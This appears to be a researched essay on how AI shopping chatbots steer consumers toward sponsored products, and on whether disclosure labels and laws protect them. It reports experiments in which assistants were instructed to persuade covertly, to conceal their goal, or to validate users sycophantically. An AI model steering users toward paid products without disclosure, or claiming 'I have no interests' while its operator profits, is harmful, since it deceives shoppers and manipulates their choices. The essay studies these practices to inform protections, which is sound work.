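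Even experts struggled to identify the tactics without the plan. When two of the researchers independently marked the tactics in 100 replies, their agreement was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was close to chance. A shopper who reads the replies once, while focused on choosing headphones, is unlikely to do better.

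### When shoppers learn about the steering

People in the e-book experiment could keep the book they chose or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the five versions of the shop. The researchers conclude that the persuading chatbots produced genuine conviction, since the shoppers they persuaded kept their books about as often as those who chose without persuasion.

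The same figures show that the conviction was weak everywhere. About two thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book that typically sold for over $7, and in pilot tests nearly everyone preferred two dollars. It is easier to steer someone between books that she values at less than $2 than between pairs of headphones that cost $150. The 61% should therefore not be taken as an estimate for expensive purchases. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead, but nobody knew this while choosing.)

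They then told people which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points on the search page, which could be chance, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by about 5 points with each of the three persuading chatbots. With the unlabelled persuading chatbot, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book now took the money, so about five in six stuck with a book after learning that the chatbot had pushed sponsored titles. Five people switched the other way.

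A large fall would have been good evidence that people had relied on the chatbot's neutrality, but a small one is harder to interpret. People already knew the book's price, rating and description, and learning about the sponsorship changed none of these. The fall was as large among people who had seen the warning label as among those who had not, which the researchers take as a sign that people learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the label.

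### Noticing and following anyway

In an earlier experiment, more people noticed the steering, but noticing did not protect them from it. In January 2024, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in Britain chat for ten minutes with a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore* (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024). The assistant had instructions to steer half of them subtly towards one novel and half towards the other, without lying. Participants then said which they would buy, though nobody bought anything.

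Participants were 36 percentage points more likely to choose a novel when the assistant favoured it than when the assistant favoured the other one, so about one person in three would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other way. One participant said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant conceded that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was closer to fantasy, but suggested that trying an unfamiliar genre was exciting. It later added that *Norwegian Wood* had a clearer ending. The participant chose *Norwegian Wood* and thanked the assistant.

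Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these named the right book. Steering was easier to notice than in the e-book experiment. Participants were told that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, they had only two books to compare, and they could earn a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering. Because the assistant steered everyone, people who said "yes" out of general suspicion were also correct. The question may have raised suspicion too, so 61% may overstate how many noticed during the chat.

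The steering worked both on people who noticed it and on those who did not. It seemed somewhat weaker among those who noticed, but the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.09). Similarly, the investors who knew that a bank would earn a bonus still followed its chatbot. Someone may realise that an assistant is steering them towards *Norwegian Wood* and still think it gives good reasons to read the novel.

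### Seeing the product but not the advertisement

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, found that people can notice a promoted product without realising it is an advertisement. In their study, 179 Americans used a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some used an ordinary version, and others used one that worked brands into its answers, with or without a "Sponsored" link in the corner.

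Between 67% and 88% of the people who received ads noticed products or brands in the answers, depending on the version, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant could not tell whether it was advertising because the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Another compared it to a search engine, which also highlights popular products. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. The GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads got the highest ratings for credibility and helpfulness, ahead of the version without ads.

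A few participants recognised the advertising immediately. One thought it was "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". The ads stood out because this participant expected chatbots not to advertise. A firm belief in neutrality might therefore make some steering easier to notice, if the steering is blatant enough to contradict that belief.

### Choosing between two algorithms

Shoppers might notice a biased adviser more easily if they could try it alongside a better one. Schleef's *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (2026) tested this with 298 people who chose among lotteries instead of products. Each lottery paid $10, $5 or nothing, with the probabilities shown. Schleef first measured how much risk each person liked. One algorithm then ranked the lotteries only by how well they suited that person, while the other, the "platform" algorithm, also favoured lotteries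 that were cheap for the platform to pay out.

Participants made ten choices from each algorithm's lists, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". The platform algorithm lowered their expected winnings by $0.72 per choice, or about 13%. They adapted by choosing lotteries almost two places further down its lists on average. Each then received $1 to keep or spend on improving their chances of getting one of the algorithms for the last ten rounds. Of the 298 participants, 150 paid for the better algorithm, 88 paid for the worse one and 60 paid nothing.

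Schleef concludes that people undervalue a better algorithm, because each extra dollar they stood to gain from it raised what they would pay by only $0.15 (standard error $0.07). The prices in the experiment make this debatable. Moving from an even chance of the better algorithm to certainty cost $1. Because only one of the ten rounds could pay out, this was worth only $0.36 to the average participant, half of the $0.72 she stood to gain per choice. Someone who cared only about money should have paid nothing unless she stood to gain more than $2 per choice from the better algorithm. By that standard, many of the 150 participants paid too much.

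Among the people who paid for an algorithm, 63% picked the one that served them better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The other 88 paid for the worse one, even after twenty rounds with all the odds shown. A chatbot's customer has less to go on, because she usually sees only one adviser, and that adviser also describes the alternatives.

### No view of the adviser's motives

The low detection rates could mean that many shoppers believe chatbots are neutral and so have no reason to look for bias, but they fit equally well with shoppers never having thought about the chatbot's motives. The e-book experiment does not show which explanation is right because it did not measure belief in neutrality. Before the task, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted AI recommendations and whether they worried about AI's influence on their decisions, but not whether they thought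 a chatbot might have an interest in what they chose.

Several results fit the second kind of shopper better. A warning that the chatbot would promote some products should have startled firm believers in neutrality and made them follow its advice much less, but it had a modest effect at most. Tang and colleagues' participants described products as suggestions or as popular brands, which suggests that many had not asked why the products were there. Most people did report steering in Werner and colleagues' experiment, where the instructions mentioned a seller's preferences and a correct answer earned money. Campbell and Kirmani's work on salespeople predicts this pattern. Shoppers of the second kind could also voice suspicion when PartnerCentric's pollsters mentioned advertisers, yet fail to notice a chatbot pushing sponsored titles.

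An open question, asked before anyone mentions bias, would help to separate shoppers who never thought about the chatbot's interests from those who believe it is neutral. Before revealing the AI's hidden aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what it had been trying to achieve. In a shopping experiment, a participant who wrote that the chatbot was "helping me find a book" would probably belong to the first group, while one who wrote that it had "nothing to sell" would belong to the second.

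## What do disclosures of sponsorship do to people who take advice?

Disclosing sponsorship often makes people more suspicious, but rarely makes them discount slanted advice enough. Yet virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a pair to the woman shopping for headphones and labels it "Sponsored." The disclosure can protect her only if she gets through four steps.

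1. She sees the label.
2. She understands it as a sign of motive, meaning that someone has paid because they want her to buy.
3. She links the motive to the advice, and suspects that it may be why the chatbot praised this pair and said little about a cheaper one.
4. She discounts the advice by the right amount, so that she neither rejects a good pair nor overpays for a mediocre one.

Most research on these steps concerns human advisers, television, blogs and news sites, and some people fail at each step.

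### Seeing the label and understanding it

Many people miss disclosures altogether. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that awareness of disclosures is rather low, although people who do notice one go on to use their persuasion knowledge. On social media, users scan posts quickly for minimal signs of advertising, a habit that *Blending In or Standing Out?* (2025) links to "native ad blindness". (Native advertising is paid material that looks like the content around it.)

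*The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles* reports an experiment with 343 people, who were more likely to recognise a sponsored article as advertising when its label was visually prominent or included a logo. But the logo also led more readers to mistake the label for a separate display advertisement rather than a disclosure about the article.

Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 473 results from 61 papers, covering 278,791 people, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020). The table gives the average correlation between disclosure and each of several reactions. A correlation of zero would mean that disclosure made no difference.

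| Reaction to sponsored content | Correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognising it as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Resisting it | 0.11 |
| Finding the source or message credible | −0.13 |
| Liking the brand | −0.11 |
| Intending to buy or take similar action | −0.02 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.26 means, roughly, that the average person who saw a disclosure recognised the advertising more clearly than 70% of those who saw none. Credibility fell by about half as much. Intentions hardly changed, and a small sample is unlikely to be the reason, since the result comes from 19 data sets with more than 137,000 people.

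Eisend and colleagues also separated recognising an advertisement from understanding its purpose. In their statistical model, people who recognised the content as advertising remembered the brand better, but only those who understood that it was meant to persuade them liked the brand less. Some links in the model rely on only three or four results, so the exact estimates are uncertain, but the effects of wording are consistent with it. Labels that mentioned an intent to persuade increased understanding about twice as much as other labels (0.45 against 0.20), though only six results came from labels of this kind.

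Timing also mattered. Disclosures that people saw after the content reduced its credibility considerably (−0.42), while those they saw during it made no difference on average. Chatbot labels may therefore have little effect on credibility, since they appear next to the advice as people read it.

A newer meta-analysis, *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2025), found that persuasion knowledge and credibility account for part of influencers' effect on marketing outcomes, but it did not examine disclosure separately. Influencers who disclose may even benefit. *Effects of explicit sponsorship disclosure on user engagement* (2024) used Facebook and Instagram data and two online experiments, and found that explicit disclosure made users more aware of the advertising but also won their favour because it seemed transparent. *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising*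 (2023) tested both effects with 133 readers and found that labels did make native advertising less persuasive by activating persuasion knowledge.

A label can have no effect if it tells people nothing new, even when nearly everyone sees it. In the experiment on policy issues in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a label that only identified the chatbot as AI made no difference, although 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. In every group, between 98% and 99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI. Surveys that ask people whether they noticed a label may be unreliable, because 29.5% of the participants who saw no label in this experiment remembered one.

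Customers may learn equally little from a "Sponsored" label on a shop's own chatbot, but the same label in a general chat assistant would be new information to anyone who thought the assistant was neutral.

### Discounting by the right amount

A person who knows an adviser's motive still has to work out how it affected the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Cain argues that people do this badly because they think of conflicts of interest as corruption. Much biased advice comes from people who sincerely believe in it, so someone who looks for dishonesty and finds none will see no reason to adjust for the bias. Cain cites research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctors were affected.

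This misconception could do even more harm with a chatbot, which can give slanted advice without itself being dishonest, so shoppers have no dishonesty to detect.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people discount advice correctly, in an experiment that the thesis describes in full. They recruited 147 students and had some guess the value of the coins in six jars while others advised them. Each jar held between $10 and $30. Advisers knew this range and could examine the jars closely, while guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Guessers earned more the closer their guesses were to the true value.

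The researchers paid one group of advisers for the guessers' accuracy, so advisers and guessers had the same interest. They paid the other advisers more when the guess was too high. In half of those cases, a notice in large bold type under the advice told the guesser how the adviser earned money.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
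|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average gap between advice and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Average error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest made their advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4 when guessers knew about the conflict, but guessers discounted the advice by less than $2.50 more, an increase that was not statistically significant. Guesses became less accurate and guessers earned less, though the drop in earnings was of borderline significance (p = 0.052).

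Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, and may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener "has been warned". *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further studies.

The coin-jar result is harder to interpret because people tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and guessers who saw the disclosure averaged $18.14. Their individual guesses were still further off, but a guesser who sensibly discounted the advice could end up with a worse answer than one who accepted it.

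The thesis therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. Everyone saw a photograph, a map and a description, and advisers also saw tax valuations and the prices of similar houses. Each adviser stayed with the same guesser for all four houses and had to write any disclosure by hand.

For houses that had sold for about $190,000, advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time the guessers clearly discounted the advice more after a disclosure, taking off about 40% of the exaggeration, compared with about 24% without one. Because the advisers had exaggerated more, the guessers were no more accurate, and their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

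An unpublished experiment by Cain and Moore, which the thesis also describes, suggests why people discount too little. They asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, each student saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low, with a notice attributing it to someone trying to push answers up, someone trying to push them down, chance, or someone who "may have been trying" to influence the student. High figures led to higher answers, and which notice the students read made no significant difference. Psychologists call this anchoring. A number that comes to mind pulls a person's estimate towards it even when she knows she should ignore it.

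### The dispute over disclosure

Other researchers have found that disclosure can improve advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three such results, all from experiments that changed the original conditions. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advisers, and Sah found it in clinical settings, where professional norms put the patient first.

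Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to identify a liar. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many recommended numbers outside it, so listeners who later learned the true value could see that the adviser had lied. The original advisers knew only a broad range and could always plausibly claim that they had meant well. Church and Kuang's system always punished bad advisers when a listener requested it, and they acknowledged that real sanctions would have "less teeth".

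Cain was defending his own experiments, but the distinction he draws is reasonable and matters for shopping. A chatbot that recommends a sponsored pair of headphones can nearly always give a defensible reason for the choice. The shopper gets so little feedback on her purchases that she is more like the guessers in the coin experiment than like Koch and Schmidt's listeners.

In the house-price experiment, the guessers learned some of the true prices along the way, but this did not make disclosure work. Cain points out that professional advisers also learn from experience, since they deal with many clients and can learn how to influence them. A company with millions of chatbot conversations can do this on a much larger scale.

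Reputation may not solve the problem either. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts of interest worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Which effects need a human adviser?

A disclosure can create social pressure to follow advice that people distrust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found, according to Cain and Banker, that people felt obliged to follow the adviser after a disclosure, partly because refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure diminished when people could leave quietly or had another excuse for refusing. Cain's thesis suggests that people may also feel pressure because an adviser who discloses a personal interest can seem to be asking for a favour.

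These effects probably carry over poorly to AI, because a shopper can close a chat window without offending anyone and has no relationship to protect. The effects could persist to some degree with a chatbot that people treat as a companion, or with one that transfers customers to human staff.

Disclosure could also increase trust by suggesting expertise or openness. In Cain's example, a doctor tells a patient that the maker of a drug funds her research. The patient might conclude that the doctor is unusually honest or knows the drug well. Cain's thesis does not test this idea, though it cites evidence that managers who disclose bad financial news seem more credible for a while. A shopper might likewise suppose that a chatbot partnered with a headphone maker has better information about headphones.

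Anchoring should carry over almost unchanged, because it works even with random numbers. If a chatbot first suggests a $150 pair, a shopper may judge other prices against that figure whether or not she trusts the chatbot. The bias also remains hard to estimate, because a "Sponsored" label does not show how much the payment changed the recommendation.

Moral licensing is different because it depends on the adviser's conscience. A model whose instructions stay the same has no guilt that disclosure could relieve, so disclosure could be more useful with AI than with people. In the house-price experiment, if advisers had not exaggerated more after disclosing, and guessers had still taken off 40% of the exaggeration instead of 24%, the guesses would have been about $7,000 closer to the true price, though still well above it.

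However, the people who write a chatbot's instructions can feel that disclosure gives them permission to bias its advice. If labels reduce sales, they can also make the chatbot's sales talk stronger to compensate. Experiments that use the same chatbot with and without a disclosure leave out these responses, so they may overestimate how much disclosure would protect customers in a real market.

### Labels in chatbot answers

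People's preferences about where an advertisement should appear depend on whether it is labelled as sponsored. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations, each with a chatbot's answer and a matching advertisement, and placed the advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They made each version with and without a "Sponsored" label. People then made 18,576 judgements, comparing the placements two at a time on six qualities, including how naturally the text read, how appropriate the advertisement was and which version they preferred overall.

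The researchers converted the choices into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so that 0.25 means no particular preference.

| Position of the advertisement | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, with label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

People preferred unlabelled advertisements blended into the later part of the answer, but preferred labelled ones after the answer, where ChatGPT puts its advertisements. A company that tested unlabelled advertisements and chose the most popular position would therefore make advertising hard to tell apart from advice.

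Ai and colleagues asked people which advertisement they would click if they had to click one, rather than observing real clicks. They compared positions within each version, not the labelled version with the unlabelled one, so their results show how a label changes the preferred layout but not whether it makes readers more sceptical of the product.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), another account of Tang and colleagues' experiment, reports that participants found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it disclosed its advertisements. Unlabelled advertisements did not hurt its credibility, so people may place less trust in an operator that labels its advertisements than in one that hides them.

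Lower trust does not always mean less influence. More than half of the shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a label. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in personal advice in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw one stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third group also read that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read all of that plus a warning that this behavior harms relationships and well-being.

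The banner that only identified the AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But people who saw the warnings remained about as sure that they were in the right and about as unwilling to make amends.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. They reduced people's confidence that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, but these estimates were not statistically significant. The effects are too similar in size to show that one exists and the other does not. The experiment does show that a general warning changed both very little. It gives little support to the idea that people follow an AI mainly because they think it is objective.

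The most effective disclosure tested so far was much more specific. In the experiment on policy issues, a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions halved its influence. The quoted instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. People who saw the card argued back more in their minds, thought the chatbot colder and more manipulative, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. On average, they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they did not resist its influence by ending the conversation early.

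The researchers cannot tell which part of the card made the difference. The card may have helped by telling people which way the chatbot would push them, and so which arguments to distrust. The notice in Greubel and colleagues' savings experiment did not say which provider would earn the bank its bonus, and it did not protect investors. But Cain and Moore's students did no better when they knew the direction of the bias, though their advice was only a number, with no arguments to examine.

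## What could an AI assistant tell shoppers about its interests?

An AI assistant could help shoppers most by telling them which product somebody has paid to promote, what the payer wants and which products it never considered. A label that says only "Sponsored" would help much less. In experiments, the two disclosures that most weakened a chatbot's influence were both specific. One quoted the chatbot's instructions, and the other pointed out its manipulative phrases as people read them. Neither experiment involved a purchase, and nobody has compared the seven statements in the table with one another.

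| What the assistant discloses | What it could tell the woman shopping for headphones | Mistaken belief that this corrects |
|---|---|---|
| A label on a sponsored product | "Advertisement. The maker pays us to recommend this pair." | The chatbot chose this pair only because it suits her |
| Who earns money if she buys | "We earn $6 if you buy this pair here, $3.20 if you buy the $80 pair and nothing if you keep your old ones." | Nobody gains from the sale |
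| How it chose, and what it left out | "I compared 40 pairs from three shops. I did not look at other shops or second-hand pairs." | It searched the whole market |
| Its operator's instructions | "The company that runs this chat told me to put these two brands first." | The reasons it gives are its only reasons |
| That it has no commercial interest | "Nobody pays for my recommendations, and we earn the same whatever you buy." | Advertisers influence every chatbot |
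| A general reminder | "Companies can influence AI advice. Check before you buy." | Machines are neutral by nature |
| A truthful answer when she asks | "Yes, the maker of the first pair pays us. The other makers do not." | Whatever she assumed before she asked |

### Labels and payments

Eisend and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that a label works better if it states a purpose. "The maker pays us to recommend this pair" is therefore a better label than "Sponsored", and much better than "Partner" or "Featured", which a shopper could take for a mark of quality. But shoppers can easily ignore even a plain label, as many readers did in the e-book experiment.

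Labels also can't disclose every kind of paid influence. Qiu and Mei distinguish paid product mentions from subtler influence, such as framing a question so that one category of product looks necessary. In their example, the leading treadmill maker pays for advice that people should invest in a good treadmill. A headphone maker could likewise pay for a chatbot to emphasize how train noise harms concentration. The answer would name no brand, so there would be nothing to label. A label also can't mark a cheaper pair that the answer leaves out.

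If some recommendations carry labels, a shopper may conclude that nobody influenced the others. Labels could then increase her trust in recommendations shaped by the kinds of influence that labels cannot disclose.

AI agents that shop on people's behalf may react to labels more strongly than people do. Qiu and Mei cite research in which such agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured products that the platform endorsed. If the platform sells endorsements, a seller trying to reach these agents would do better to buy one than to buy an advertisement. A vaguer badge would then bring more sales than an honest label.

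Telling the shopper who earns money if she buys corrects the belief, central to the popular explanation, that nobody gains from the sale. In the savings experiment, disclosing a bonus did little to change investors' choices, but the notice did not identify which fund would earn it. The sample wording in the table shows which choice earns the most commission, because it lists the amounts for an expensive pair, a cheap pair and no purchase. It could still backfire if the shopper thinks $6 is too little to matter, or if the company's frankness makes her trust it more.

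### Instructions and omissions

An operator could show the shopper what it has told the assistant to do. This option has the strongest evidence, because a card of this kind halved a chatbot's influence on people's opinions. But that card revealed an order to conceal a goal, which would alarm almost anyone. An operator that knew customers would read its instructions could write "highlight premium options" instead of "push the expensive ones", which would sound like ordinary service. On a shop's own chatbot, an instruction to favour the shop's brand would surprise few people. An operator can also train a preference into a model, which leaves no instruction to show.

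An assistant could also explain how it chose, which would address a different mistake. A shopper cannot correct for products she never sees, and she may miss some when chatbots favour established brands. If the assistant says "I compared 40 pairs from three shops", she at least knows where else to look. A chatbot that answers from memory could not honestly say this, because it has no list of the pairs it considered.

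Schott, Hienert and Lattenkamp (2026), in *Cleo*, describe a laptop adviser that has such a list. A language model turns the customer's words into requirements, so that "casual gaming" becomes a dedicated graphics chip and 32 GB of memory. A separate program then removes laptops with the wrong brand or type of graphics chip from a catalogue of 3,638. It scores the rest on how far they miss the customer's price, memory, storage and screen size, and ranks the lowest total first. It breaks ties in favour of lower prices and higher ratings. A button marked "Why this ranking?" shows all the scores.

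Publishing a fixed rule for choosing between equally suitable products is useful because it leaves no room for payments to decide those choices. Payments that affect only such ties are the hardest kind to detect. The operator could still favor some products through its choice of what to include in the catalogue or how much weight to give each feature.

Cleo also shows that an accurate explanation of a ranking may not explain the advice a customer acts on. In its developers' example, a customer with a £1,000 budget wants a terabyte of storage. Lower scores rank higher, so a £1,291 laptop that scores 0.58 ranks above an £887 laptop that has half the storage and scores 0.97. However, the language model's written comparison calls the cheaper laptop the best fit. Its advice may be sensible given the budget, but the panel explains a ranking that the advice does not follow. A seller's language model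 could depart from an honest ranking in the same way for worse reasons.

Schott and colleagues have not yet tested Cleo with users, and they acknowledge that its explanations may be tiring to read. A table of decimals could also make the advice look more scientific than it is. This risk matters more for headphones than for laptops, because catalogues have no reliable number for comfort.

### "I have no interests"

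A shopper who asks a chatbot whether it has a stake in what she buys wants to know how far to trust its advice, and that depends more on the company behind the model than on the model itself. The reply "I have no interests" may well be true of the model, which earns no commission, but it leaves out the company's interests. Similarly, a shop assistant on a flat salary could truthfully say "I get nothing out of this" on a day when his manager has ordered him to clear the stock of one brand.

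When an assistant says it is disinterested, the shopper hears a promise of independence, and perhaps even of accuracy. The claim can also do more harm than silence, because many shoppers seem never to have considered a chatbot's motives, and it reassures them just as they start to wonder. Nobody seems to have tested the claim's effect, but some participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' clothing study readily took up the idea.

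A better reply would name the company: "I don't earn anything myself, but the company that runs me gets $6 if you buy this pair here." It takes no longer to read, and the shopper doesn't have to work out the difference between a model and its operator.

An assistant without advertisements or commissions could truthfully tell a shopper, "Nobody pays for my recommendations, and we earn the same whatever you buy." This would correct the mistaken belief, common among PartnerCentric's respondents, that advertisers must already be influencing the advice. But a dishonest operator can make the same claim, and shoppers can't tell which claims are true. Even a true claim can make shoppers trust the advice too much, because models can favour famous brands without any payment. A careful operator would add that sellers can write their product pages to influence the answer.

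A truthful reply to a direct question reaches the shopper when she cares about the answer, but the model may not have the information to give one. It can report what its instructions contain, but it can't see its operator's contracts unless someone gives it access. A model whose instructions never mention a deal could mistakenly answer "no." Until operators connect their assistants to a current record of payments, the honest reply is "Not that I know of, but I can't see the company's agreements." Answering when asked also doesn't help people who never ask, and in the experiments those were probably the people who most needed to know.

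### Warnings that make people reject good advice

A disclosure can also do harm by putting shoppers off useful advice. Going by the savings experiment, a chatbot that only occasionally promotes the worse product still improves people's choices on average. If a warning persuaded everyone to ignore the chatbot, that gain would disappear, and most of the loss would fall on people who choose badly without help.

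A good disclosure therefore has to reduce people's reliance on slanted advice more than their reliance on sound advice. A general reminder cannot do this, because it appears with every answer, slanted or sound. At best it makes people a little more wary of all advice, as the warnings about flattery did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, and people will probably stop reading it after several conversations.

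So far, the danger of people ignoring disclosures looks greater than that of overreaction. The bank's disclosed bonus did not put investors off its chatbot's good advice. The clearest overreaction was in Luo and colleagues' sales calls, where customers bought far less once they knew that the caller was a bot. Disclosing that an adviser is a machine can put people off good offers without revealing who profits.

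### What the law requires in the United States

Many chatbot laws are about identity. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. Operators avoid liability by disclosing that the bot is a bot. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) reports that a growing number of states have similar rules for commercial chatbots, and a U.S. Senate bill (2026) would extend the duty to every AI chatbot in the country. Other new laws concern how companies make advertisements. Stanciuc's *Pennsylvania AI ads law* (2026) reports fines of up to $3,000 for leaving misleading AI-made advertisements unlabelled. Under all these rules, a shopper can learn that she is talking to a machine or looking at an artificial face without learning who is paying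 for it.

The rules that do cover payment are older and more general. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC explains in its Endorsement Guides that people who recommend a product must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that their audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight the recommendation carries. For example, a headphone reviewer who earns an affiliate commission has to tell readers. The FTC wrote the guides for celebrities, reviewers and influencers, and nobody has settled how they apply when software makes the recommendation. But Section 5 covers any business that misleads consumers about something important to their choice, and even a literally true statement can mislead. An assistant that says "I have no interests" could mislead shoppers if its operator earns a commission.

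In July 2026 the FTC proposed a theory of deception that would fit hidden sponsorship well. Its central claim, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), is that companies are likely to deceive users when they steer AI outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from what users reasonably expect. According to lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the argument starts from the companies' own marketing, which the commission treats as a promise of the best available answer. By that logic, a company that calls its answers independent has made a promise the commission can enforce. However, the FTC (2026) announced the proposal as a response to "undisclosed ideological objectives", and its main target was state laws such as Colorado's AI act.

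Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by describing its model's aims truthfully. A one-sentence disclosure could therefore protect the company legally even if most of its customers overlook it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the commission to withdraw the statement. EFF (2026) argues that the statement would make a government agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the disclaimers would worsen the violation of free speech. It also argues that the statement is vague and beyond the commission's powers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes a precedent for political trouble from 1978, when the commission proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods during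 children's programmes and Congress responded by curbing the agency.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) is a bill that has not become law. It would require operators of chatbots and AI search summaries with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a commercial arrangement leads an answer to mention, rank or omit a brand, even if the user had not asked about products. They would also have to disclose affiliate links, and any instructions, sources or training data that a third party supplied or paid for under such an arrangement. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, introduced the bill on 25 August with the support of two consumer groups, according to the Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner's *Magaziner Introduces Bill* (2026).

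The notice would have to describe the relationship, appear with or before the advice, be visible without scrolling, and stay with the conversation when someone saves or shares it. A voice assistant could not read the notice more quietly than the rest of its answer. Users would be able to ask whether an arrangement lay behind any answer, and operators would have to keep an up-to-date internal register of these arrangements.

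The bill covers more of the options in the table than any existing rule does, but it leaves gaps. It defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that influences the content of an answer, so a company that denies influence can deny that it has anything to disclose. The definition may also miss a retailer whose assistant favours its own brand, since the retailer may have made no exchange with anybody. The register would be internal, and the bill does not require operators to connect it to the assistant that has to answer users' questions.

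Its remedies suit small purchases better. An injured customer could recover her actual loss or up to $1,000 for each violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the $1,000 if the violation was wilful. A customer who overpaid by $30 for headphones would then have a reason to sue, though she would first have to find out what had happened.

At the state level, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and tracks advertising restrictions as one of many possible provisions. Utah already restricts advertising in mental health chatbots under a law that took effect in May 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Enforcement against paid advice has not gone beyond investigation. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New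 York subpoenaed the company's records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, and that OpenAI is cooperating. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, but the claims described in Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) were about dangerous medical advice and harmful conversations.

### What the law requires in the European Union

European law comes closer to requiring what a shopper needs to know. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that don't disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. It also requires services that let people search several sellers' products to explain the main factors behind the ranking, which resembles the statement about how the assistant chose. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each advertisement and identify the advertiser and whoever paid.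 The AI Act adds a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Legislators wrote the first two laws with search pages and social networks in mind, so it is debatable whether a paragraph of advice counts as a search result, or a chat assistant as an online platform.

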